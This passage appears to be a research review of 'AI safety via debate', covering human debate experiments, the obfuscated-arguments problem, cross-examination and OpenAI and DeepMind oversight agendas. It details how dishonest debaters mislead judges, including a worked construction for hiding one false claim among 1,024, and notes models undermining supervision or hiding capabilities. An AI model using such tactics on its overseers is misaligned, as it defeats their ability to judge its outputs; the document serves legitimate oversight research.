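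The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story alone, the story with excerpts, or the story with excerpts and arguments, depending on the question. Excerpts improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not. For about half of the questions, those whose wrong option had passed two separate checks of plausibility, accuracy was 68.0 per cent with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with excerpts and 71.7 per cent with excerpts and arguments. The ranking was the same for the remaining questions.

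Judges who saw arguments were also about four percentage points more likely to choose an option for each extra excerpt attached to it. A debater could exploit that habit without saying anything true. Of 91 judges surveyed, nearly a quarter said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals, because neither writer in the earlier experiment had replied to the other. The team kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw excerpts but no arguments were right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for those who saw arguments and 72.2 per cent once they had also seen the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the team changed the payments so that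 judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, wrong answers fell to between 13 and 14 per cent, with or without arguments.

Irving and Askell had said that a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expected alignment to get harder as AI systems improve. These two negative results are weaker evidence than their argument implies. The judges could search the story themselves, and the comparison group already had the excerpts the writers had chosen, so the experiments measured what the arguments added to that evidence. Judges could not ask the writers questions, and one rebuttal is not enough to narrow a dispute step by step. Still, the results count against the hope that just showing people both sides will help them judge.

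### Live debates, 2023

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used harder questions from the same collection but did not let the judge read the story. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the New York University debate team. The debaters could read the whole story and quote up to 250 characters of it in each turn, and the software marked real quotations so the judge could trust them. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, questioned the debaters if necessary, and decided whether to continue. Judges scored higher for giving the correct answer a high probability and lost a little for each extra round.

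Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback. They tested both methods with human experts and with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the expert. All the judges were human.

| Experts | Method | Sessions | Judge's accuracy (%) | Average rounds |
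|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84 | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80 | 4.2 |

When the experts were human, judges scored ten percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. With debate, the judges came within nine points of 92.5 per cent, which Michael and colleagues estimated was the best possible score because some questions were faulty. On average, these judges saw only 3.5 per cent of the story.

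With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy, apparently because GPT-4 lied badly. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, and dishonest GPT-4 consultants only 13 per cent. An experiment with poor liars makes consultancy look safer than it would be with good ones, which is why Irving and Askell had insisted on testing the winning strategy.

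The mistakes in human debates had several overlapping causes. In 46 per cent of them the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent the judge missed a clear argument, and in 29 per cent the liar exploited a false intuition the judge held. In a quarter the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. More skilled honest debaters would presumably find more of the evidence, but their opponents would improve too. Michael and colleagues accepted that there might be a dishonest strategy good enough to defeat debate that their debaters had not found.

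Judges varied widely in accuracy. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for the idea of superjudges, although picking the best judges afterwards selects for luck as well as skill. Judges who were at least 95 per cent sure were overconfident, as they were right only 88 per cent of the time.

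### Not having read the text and not being able to follow it

The judges in these live debates had not read the story being debated, but nothing suggests that they reasoned less well than the debaters. A debater could give them the information they lacked by quoting the right sentence, and the software guaranteed that the quotation was genuine. Quotations would not help a judge who has an entire mathematical proof but cannot follow it. The debaters would instead have to narrow the dispute to a step that the judge can assess, as in the 2018 example of the very long proof.

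Irving and colleagues had wanted to study debaters that reason better than the judge, but in 2018 AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks. As a substitute, they gave the debaters more knowledge than the judge by hiding a text or picture from the judge. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, likewise described the judge who has not read the story as a stand-in for a non-expert, and cautioned that the result covered only one domain.

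How much debate helps seems to depend on whether a text is hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) called the hidden text an artificial limit and tested AI judges with and without one. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, the judge was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden.

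Michael and colleagues' judges also had no opinions to overcome, since hardly anyone has a view about an obscure story. In 91 per cent of sessions, their starting probability was between 45 and 55 per cent. The study therefore did not test belief bias, the first worry of 2018. Carro and colleagues tested it in 2026 with AI debaters, human judges and no hidden text. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy, as it had with the hidden stories, while consultancy left it at about 50 per cent.

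They also studied groups of judges. When they combined individual verdicts on the debates and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting judges discuss a debate they had read did not raise accuracy further. However, the questions were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, and they did not require judges to follow long chains of reasoning.

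## OpenAI's human experiments and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2019–2020

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates on questions that the judge could read in full and still not understand. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble inside is floating in water, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melting does not change that weight.) The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. The debaters understood the physics well, but the judges did not. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

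In *Writeup* (early 2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why they studied human experts. A layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look gives the physicist a reason to be lazy or wrong. Rules that reward the physicist for honesty might also work for an AI system. The team had tried debates about a text that the judge saw only in short quotations, but settled on physics partly because the concepts themselves confused the judge.

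The OpenAI team's conditions for a good question were much like Irving and Askell's, but the debaters also had to understand why the answer was right. This ruled out a question about the odd behaviour of slinky springs. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The team did not expect debate to work when the honest side could only point to a video.

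### Why the target was 90 per cent

At first the debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to many paid online workers. It would have compared the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

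The team then stopped comparing debate with a baseline and set a fixed target, that judges should pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. A debate format that beats a baseline on average can still let a skilful liar win. In theoretical models the honest debater can always steer towards the flaw in a false argument, and Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a "fundamental, systematic advantage" in practice too. A high target was also quicker to check, because they could see that a set of rules had failed without a large statistical comparison.

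Each time the debates failed, the team identified the dishonest tactic responsible, changed the rules and tried again. If a set of rules held up, they planned to test it with harder questions, outside testers and a bounty for anyone who broke it. Even if nobody broke it, they would have remained unsure whether the rules could withstand a debater with superhuman skill. They published no overall success rate, so the case for each rule change rests on examples and the reasoning behind it.

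### Structured rounds against evasion

Dishonest debaters in the early debates often avoided being caught by not answering questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and added a new one to gain control of the discussion. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered. Debaters tended to repeat the most persuasive parts of their case instead of narrowing their disagreement.

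Liars also did well when they got to frame the problem. They would break it down in the wrong way and then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framing. The honest debater ended up attacking the liar's case instead of presenting their own.

The team replaced free text with rounds of a fixed form:

1. Both debaters argue for their positions at the same time, using two to four supporting claims and at most 250 characters.
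2. Each raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round.
5. When the debaters reach the limit on rounds, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

Computer scientists call this recursion, because the same procedure is applied to smaller and smaller claims, as in the halving of the prime counts in the 2018 paper. The team had to decide who should choose the next topic. In the early tests they let the dishonest debater choose, to avoid making the test too easy. Letting a randomly selected debater choose also caused trouble, because a liar could return to the same question on each of its turns, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could assess.

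In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a solution that lets a debater choose the topic by giving up a small part of its score. Barnes told Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, expose the mistake and recover the lost points by winning. A liar facing an honest argument has no mistake to find, so it doesn't recover the points it gives up.

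They also added the same question to every round, about which answer that round's claims supported. Without it, a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together, and the honest debater would have no false claim to challenge.

### Cross-examination against ambiguity

Narrowing the debate made ambiguity more useful to liars. Judges can more easily misread a claim when they see it apart from the argument around it, and 250 characters leave little room for definitions. Suppose a liar argues that X is true and that X implies Y. If X is true but does not imply Y on one meaning, and implies Y but is false on another, the liar can defend each step by choosing the meaning that makes it true.

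One debate was about an iceberg floating in a tub with air trapped inside it. One debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume it takes up below the waterline) increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the spill depends on the displacement of the ice and air together, which does not. The debater could therefore claim to have meant the ice alone when the opponent disputed the increase, and the ice and air together when the opponent disputed the spill.

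An honest debater could try to explain the switch, but explaining it took more words than the format allowed and did not work reliably. The judge also could not rule against everyone who spoke ambiguously, because honest debaters inevitably did too.

Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, saved just after the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot choose the meaning that would now help its side. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" includes the air. The honest debater then disputes the increase if the copy includes the air, or the spill if the copy means the ice alone. If the copy evades the question, or gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater can quote those answers to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate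 and takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

Barnes and colleagues also give an example in which a liar claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left and the second count is wrong. Cross-examination makes the liar settle on one of these mistakes before knowing which the honest debater will attack.

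Barnes told Filan that she had first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless, because a debate can go in too many directions. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge.

Developers can save a copy of a model but not of a person, so the human experiments needed substitutes for questioning an earlier copy of a debater. Under one rule, a debater surprised by an answer could go back to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. This required good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. Under another rule, each debater had a teammate who saw only the earlier part of the debate and answered the questions. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, though they suspected that a debater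 might still defeat it with some mixture of evasion and inconsistency.

### Scoring rules for probabilities

Honest debaters are sometimes uncertain and need a way to say so. But a judge who simply picks whichever answer looks better rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the liar says 99.99 per cent. The claim is true in 98 cases out of 100, and in those cases the liar's figure looks better.

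Barnes and Christiano therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, under which debaters expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. Each debater's score depends on how much more probability they gave the actual outcome than their opponent did. With natural logarithms, the liar gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the liar can expect to gain about 2 points and lose about 10.6. Under this rule, training must reward debaters for their average score, not for the number of debates they win.

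Another fix to the rules let debaters state conditional probabilities. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true without knowing which of them is false. Giving each a probability of 50 per cent would leave out the fact that they conflict. The revised rules let the debater say that A is 50 per cent likely and that B has no chance of being true if A is true.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

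Cross-examination also appeared to extend what debate could settle in theory. In the 2018 argument, Alice describes a computer's memory halfway through a computation, and Bob picks the half of the computation he disputes. This works only if her description fits into the debate. If the memory is too large, she can describe it only vaguely, and one reading of her description may fit the first half and another the second, even if no reading fits both. Bob then cannot tell which half to challenge, just as the honest debater could not pin down the word "displacement".

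With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any point in the computation. Those copies do not know which half is in dispute. If they answer consistently, Bob can proceed as if Alice had written out the whole computation in advance. A false record must contain an incorrect step, and Bob narrows the debate to that step, which involves only a few bits. If Alice then changes a bit to make the step look right, Bob asks an early copy for the same bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

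On this basis, Barnes and colleagues claimed that debate could settle problems in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. NEXP resembles NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Theorists already knew that a checker with limited time could verify such proofs by questioning two powerful provers who cannot communicate. Debate theorists still use cross-examination, for example in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

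Like the 2018 theorem, this result requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to find one bad step in an exponentially long record that nobody has written down, and he has to know how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assumed he would know, because both debaters are copies of one model. A reader objected that even identical debaters might not know each other's plans, since each could spend its effort on its own side of the argument. The reply was that the debaters could share the model's internal calculations, although the details were uncertain.

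### Concerns in early 2020

Barnes and colleagues listed several problems they had not solved, including how a judge should interpret a concession. Their instructions told judges that a conceded objection was probably valid. But an honest debater who is already likely to win may concede an invalid objection if disputing it would lower their chance of winning, so a concession is weak evidence that the objection is valid.

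Cross-examination might also leave the game with no equilibrium. A debater does better when its own copies agree with one another, but worse when its opponent, which is also a copy, can predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must make the same move or lose, but cannot secretly agree on one. A team that always plays rock loses to paper, and teammates who choose independently at random make different moves two times out of three. "AI safety via debate" had expressed the hope that every equilibrium would be honest, but that does not help if there is no equilibrium for training to approach.

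Another concern was that training might not reward debaters for becoming less dishonest, in which case gradient descent could fail to find the honest strategy. The judge was told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so proof that a debater had lied would settle the debate. Under such a judge, honesty is the best strategy if it beats every dishonest one. Early in training, however, both debaters may be lying, and the judge might not reliably favour the one who lies less. A reader suggested that the more blatant liar would usually be caught first, which would push training towards honesty. That would depend on how judges treated lies about irrelevant points.

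A liar might also force a draw by delaying or confusing the debate, perhaps through cross-examination itself. If liars can usually do this, developers cannot use debate, even if honest debaters never lose. Barnes and colleagues were especially worried about arguments too long or confusing for either debater to understand.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to show that the water in one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she could not say which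 step was mistaken.

A judge might prefer the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler, but would then be weighing two whole arguments against each other. Debate is supposed to avoid this by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano called such cases obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is so large that a search would probably miss them. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing optimally might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often construct such arguments in ordinary language, about ordinary physics, and make them look much like honest ones.

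One debater presents a long argument and says it probably contains no flaw. The other says it must contain one but cannot locate it. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long argument that is correct. If judges trust the long argument, dishonest debaters can win by obfuscating, but if they side with the objector, honest debaters cannot win with long arguments. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct.

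To build an obfuscated argument, a liar picks a relevant subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim should probably be true if the liar's answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then asserts that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater does not know which. When the honest debater attacks one of them, the liar defends it in the same way. After many rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has built up enough false assumptions to easily defend a false conclusion.

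### One false claim in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano work through the construction in formal logic. The statement P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", and logicians count it as false only when P is true and Q is false. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A with a 50 per cent chance of being true and asserts two things:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Claims (1) and (2) together imply F. Only (1) is true if A is true, and only (2) is true if A is false. The honest debater does not know whether A is true, so they can only guess which claim to attack.

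The liar can split each claim again, using new statements B and C that also have an even chance of being true:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The first pair implies (1) and the second pair implies (2). Exactly one of the four claims is false.

| A | B | C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | (1.1) |
| False | False | Either | (1.2) |
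| True | Either | True | (2.1) |
| True | Either | False | (2.2) |

If the statements are independent, each row has a probability of one in four. In this second kind of split, a true claim produces two true claims, while a false claim produces one true and one false. Starting from a false claim, each level doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is false. After ten levels, the tree ends in 1,024 claims, called leaves, one of which is false. An honest debater who guesses at every split has one chance in 1,024 of reaching it. Otherwise, the judge examines the last claim, correctly finds it true, and the liar wins. The liar does not have to invent the whole tree, because the debate passes through only ten of its splits.

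### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. The honest debater argues that it has smaller factors, citing a standard test that shows it is not prime and a proof that the test works. The liar picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The example is clearest if the debaters consider only possible factors up to the square root of RSA-2048, a range that contains exactly one of the two primes. One of the liar's statements must then be false. If the honest debater could always tell which, it could find the prime by halving the range at most 1,024 times.

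The liar can answer that the honest debater's proof also contains a mistake that the liar cannot locate, which makes the two positions look almost symmetrical.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The liar's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there is none.

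As of 1 December 2026, the largest number of this kind that anyone had publicly factored was 896 bits long, compared with 2,048 for RSA-2048, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring it in September with Anthropic's model Claude. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but at the end of November Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. If someone found a fast way to factor, the RSA-2048 example would no longer work, but liars could still use any other search that neither debater can complete.

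### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano wrote out dishonest physics arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by examining every claim. As far as they could tell, liars could make similar arguments about every physics question the team had studied.

If judges distrusted every long argument in which each step has to hold, they would distrust honest arguments too, because those also took that form. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half of the tree was complete. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Even at that level, if 30 independent claims are each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 74 per cent.

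A reader proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they worried that an expert may suspect obfuscation because, after solving many physics problems, they sense that one approach will get messy. The expert may be right and still have no argument that would persuade a layperson.

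The experimental evidence is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that liars could do this in general. They had written several such arguments, reviewed them and concluded that someone who practised could become good at it. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. If independent experts could find the flaws quickly, the physics examples would be much weaker evidence, although the formal construction would still hold.

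### What Barnes and Christiano withdrew

The earlier hope depended on the factored cognition hypothesis. Barnes and Christiano described it as the idea that much of what a model knows has a supporting argument that people can follow step by step, even if the whole argument is far too long to read. In December 2020 they still found this plausible, but they no longer believed that debate could verify a conclusion just because such an argument existed. The debaters also had to be able to find any flaws in the argument.

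The OpenAI researchers now thought that people could more or less trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. In the analogy with complexity classes, if the debaters are limited to P, debate can solve only problems in MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and writes a proof, which Arthur checks. MA is like NP, except that the checker may use random choices and has a small chance of error. Debate limited to MA therefore loses most of the power that the second debater was supposed to add in the 2018 theorem.

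Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. A co-author replied that this would work and was close to how debate might run in practice. But it works only when the argument is short enough to write out, so it is limited to problems in the complexity class MA.

Larger arguments can still be trustworthy if they are robust, meaning that the conclusion is correct unless many steps are wrong. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least a tenth of the steps contain errors. If it is false, checking 44 steps at random would find an error about 99 per cent of the time. If instead a single error among a million steps is enough to make the conclusion false, the same check would find that error about once in 23,000 attempts. Barnes and Christiano thought debate might still verify arguments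 too large for an unaided person, but that these arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments this small or this robust. Experts often have good reason to be 90 per cent confident of an answer but cannot, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. The experts use concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust those concepts because of long experience.

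A model may similarly rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. Barnes told Filan that to defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to state how well it worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to dispute either figure. To continue, the debaters would have to remember how the rule performed on smaller and smaller parts of the data, which no reasonably efficient system would do.

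The problem also applied to iterated amplification, a related proposal by Christiano in which a model learns to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and combining the answers. Some splits may include questions that the model cannot answer. One of the authors wrote that people could not always tell these splits from good ones without working through the whole tree of questions.

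Barnes and Christiano described two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Later protocols do this, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Researchers could instead find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each conclusion through debate. Barnes and Christiano turned to this second approach, particularly a proposal called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation. It looks for assumptions that people find plausible and that help them predict the training data, then uses those assumptions to answer new questions. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would be more useful for this than further debates between people. By the time of her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes had stopped working on debate.

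## How research agendas at OpenAI and DeepMind described debate, 2021–2025

After Barnes stopped working on debate, OpenAI came to treat it as one of several ways for AI systems to help people grade other AI systems, and put most of its effort into a different one. Irving had moved to DeepMind, which still called the method debate and by 2025 had made it the main focus of its scalable oversight work.

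### What OpenAI kept of debate

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied the smallest piece of a debate, a single criticism, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Contractors who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than contractors working alone. When a summary was deliberately misleading, with a flaw that was hard to spot, contractors found that flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's criticisms and 27 per cent without them.

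The critic in these experiments learned by imitating criticisms that people wrote, and it did not compete against an opponent. Saunders and colleagues mentioned debate as one of three earlier proposals for using AI to help human evaluators, alongside iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. In recursive reward modelling, people train a model to help them evaluate a task, then use its help to judge harder work, including the work of the next helper. By their analogy with complexity classes, debate and recursive reward modelling can solve the same class of problems in a given number of steps, so they had no theoretical reason to prefer debate.

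Saunders and colleagues ran one test of debate, using its shortest possible version, in which a model gives an answer, a critic raises one objection, and the judge accepts the answer unless the objection is helpful. In place of the judge, they used a model's estimate of whether people would find the objection helpful. The task was to pick the honest summary from a pair containing one honest and one misleading summary. Generating more objections and keeping the best one improved the choices, but accuracy levelled off below what the model achieved by directly predicting whether each summary had a flaw. They took this to suggest that simple two-step debate would work less well on this task than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on people's ratings. They cautioned that their stand-in judge may have favoured nit-picking and that larger models might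 do better. They also thought debate might be harder to get started than recursive reward modelling, because debate needs a reliable model of which objections are good, whereas a person who is using objections as help can look through several and ignore the bad ones.

Two months later OpenAI published a research agenda, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which names debate once, in a list with recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification. It calls recursive reward modelling the basis of the company's "main direction". Its example models are all helpers that summarise chapters, find supporting quotations or write critical comments. OpenAI thought it was probably very difficult to find a method that would keep working however capable AI became, so it lowered its target to aligning a system good enough to do alignment research. The 2018 theorem, which concerns debaters of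 unlimited ability, mattered less for this target.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that was to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, using a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), doesn't mention debate. It refers only to using AI systems to "assist evaluation of other AI systems", which it calls scalable oversight. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, did mention debate three weeks later in an interview with Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He described scalable oversight as "a portfolio of ideas and techniques" and gave debate as the first of four typical examples. So OpenAI had not rejected debate, but its announcement included it only implicitly, as a form of AI-assisted evaluation.

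### The limits OpenAI stated

Saunders and colleagues state one key assumption, that evaluating the help is easier than evaluating the original work. Checking a reported bug, for example, is easier than finding it. This assumption resembles the central claim of 2018 but is weaker, because it concerns how much work the judge has to do rather than who wins when one side lies. A false objection could be easy to read and still persuade. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to tell misleading criticisms of good answers from good criticisms of poor ones.

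They also doubted that easier questions always exist. Asking how to solve climate change may lead to complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change.

Another limitation was that a model may detect a flaw it cannot put into words. An honest debater in that position could lose to a fluent dishonest one. To measure how much models leave unsaid, Saunders and colleagues had a model write pairs of answers, then picked the better of each pair using either the model's own score for whether an answer was flawed or its written criticisms, which people rated for severity. If the score picks better answers than the criticisms do, the model has information that its criticisms leave out. The score did better on summaries and logic puzzles, but the criticisms did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap did not shrink as models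 became more capable.

The paper's list of seven limitations covers the judges and the chance that honest criticism fails. It also includes the models' training, which was only by imitation. Larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. Nobody knew whether this would continue if reinforcement learning trained both answering and criticising. The list omits deployment and the computation an honest critic would need.

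OpenAI's 2022 agenda lists five limitations of its programme as a whole. AI helpers could amplify their own subtle biases or vulnerabilities. OpenAI was investing too little in robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Lessons from current models might not carry over to much more capable ones. The hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous. None of these limitations concerns whether honest arguments beat dishonest ones or whether an honest debater could find the flaw in a long argument.

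*Introducing Superalignment* has no such list, but a footnote adds two assumptions that could fail as AI improves: that models generalise well once deployed, and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. A failure of the second would resemble exploration hacking, which neither of the 2022 lists covers.

One hope in 2018 was that debate would produce systems about as capable as those trained without safety measures. Leike relaxed this for automated alignment researchers. He told Filan that such a system "doesn't have to compete in the market", so OpenAI could accept a less capable one if it could trust it more. This reasoning applies only to systems a company keeps for its own research.

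### Irving's view from DeepMind, 2022

Filan (2022) opened the interview *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* by asking, "What happened to AI Safety via Debate?" Irving, who then led DeepMind's scalable alignment team, answered that he was still working on it. He had broadened the idea to cover any way for people and machines to discuss a problem and reach answers that people would endorse after reflection.

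Irving had also given up the silent judge of 2018, because people need to ask questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood. He expected training to encourage this, since a debater who thinks she is winning has a reason to ask the judge's opinion while she can still correct a mistake. The trial debate at OpenAI about P and BPP had failed because nobody did this. Irving's team had also trained a model, GopherCite, to support its answers with quotations, because a debate has to end in facts the judge can check, and common knowledge doesn't provide enough of them.

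Irving was confident that future models would criticise themselves, but said of the rest that "most of it is still quite uncertain". His team had not yet built long debates with several rounds. He mentioned Barnes and Christiano's unsolved obstacle but proposed no solution.

Filan asked whether debaters that learned a lot about the judge might become better at manipulation. Irving replied that he would not feel safe with a strong, malicious debater that was harmless only because it understood people badly. He wanted safety to come from an honest equilibrium. Relying on the equilibrium leaves little protection if it turns out to be dishonest.

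Irving also divided the problem in two. Many safety researchers ask whether models will play the game or will deceive their trainers and do something else. Irving mostly assumed that models would roughly play it and worked on making the game tolerate human mistakes, though he thought both halves were necessary. He was speaking for himself in conversation, not setting out a DeepMind agenda, and he gave no list of assumptions.

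### DeepMind's requirements for debate

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (August 2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan named amplified oversight, their term for scalable oversight, as one of their team's three big bets. All the work they described under that heading was on debate.

They rejected the 2018 theorem's assumption that debaters are optimal, writing that "our AI systems are not optimal, and we should not assume they are!" Doubly-efficient debate had reduced the computation an honest debater needs, but not yet by as much as they wanted.

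Shah, Farquhar and Dragan also stated a testable requirement, that stronger debaters should make judges much more accurate. Their team's experiments had found only limited evidence of this. They thought the problem was the AI judges, since the debaters' arguments seemed good, and planned to train better judges before training the debaters. If stronger debaters still do not make the better judges much more accurate, that explanation is wrong.

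DeepMind's full plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), makes debate its main focus for scalable oversight because theorists could study debate before superhuman AI existed and language models now allowed experiments. The aim is for the judge's feedback to be as good as if the judge understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect.

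They illustrate the method with an AI system that drafts legal contracts thousands of pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, but a second system could point to a few lines that defeat the client's purpose, and a person could judge those lines quickly.

For debate to work, Shah and colleagues write, it must be "harder to avoid getting caught in a lie than to refute a lie". The 2018 paper had said that lying itself is harder. The new wording is more precise, since a lie may be easy to tell and what matters is whether an opponent can expose it. Whether the new condition holds also depends more on the rules of the debate. Shah and colleagues describe changes to the protocol as ways of making it hold, and they call whether it does "a major focus of current work".

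The agendas acknowledge that debate cannot achieve its purpose if an honest debater cannot efficiently counter arguments made in bad faith. They name obfuscated arguments as an unsolved case. They also say that oversight methods should account for conclusions that a model draws from patterns in a large body of data and cannot put into words, but they do not explain how debate would do this.

They call it a hypothesis that people can judge answers to the simpler questions that debate reduces a hard question to. People may be systematically biased even on these. For instance, they may favour long answers, particularly when they are tired or find the content hard to assess. Developers could try to model and correct for such biases, but they would need to know what the biases are.

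Training debaters is difficult in practice because they must learn a multi-turn game with a huge number of possible strategies, and a poor judge makes the reward unreliable. The debaters never start to improve if the tasks are too hard, but RLHF does nearly as well on tasks that are too easy. Shah and colleagues mention exploration hacking in connection with tests for dangerous capabilities, where a model might hide what it can do. They do not apply it to debate, although debaters also learn by trying strategies and being rewarded.

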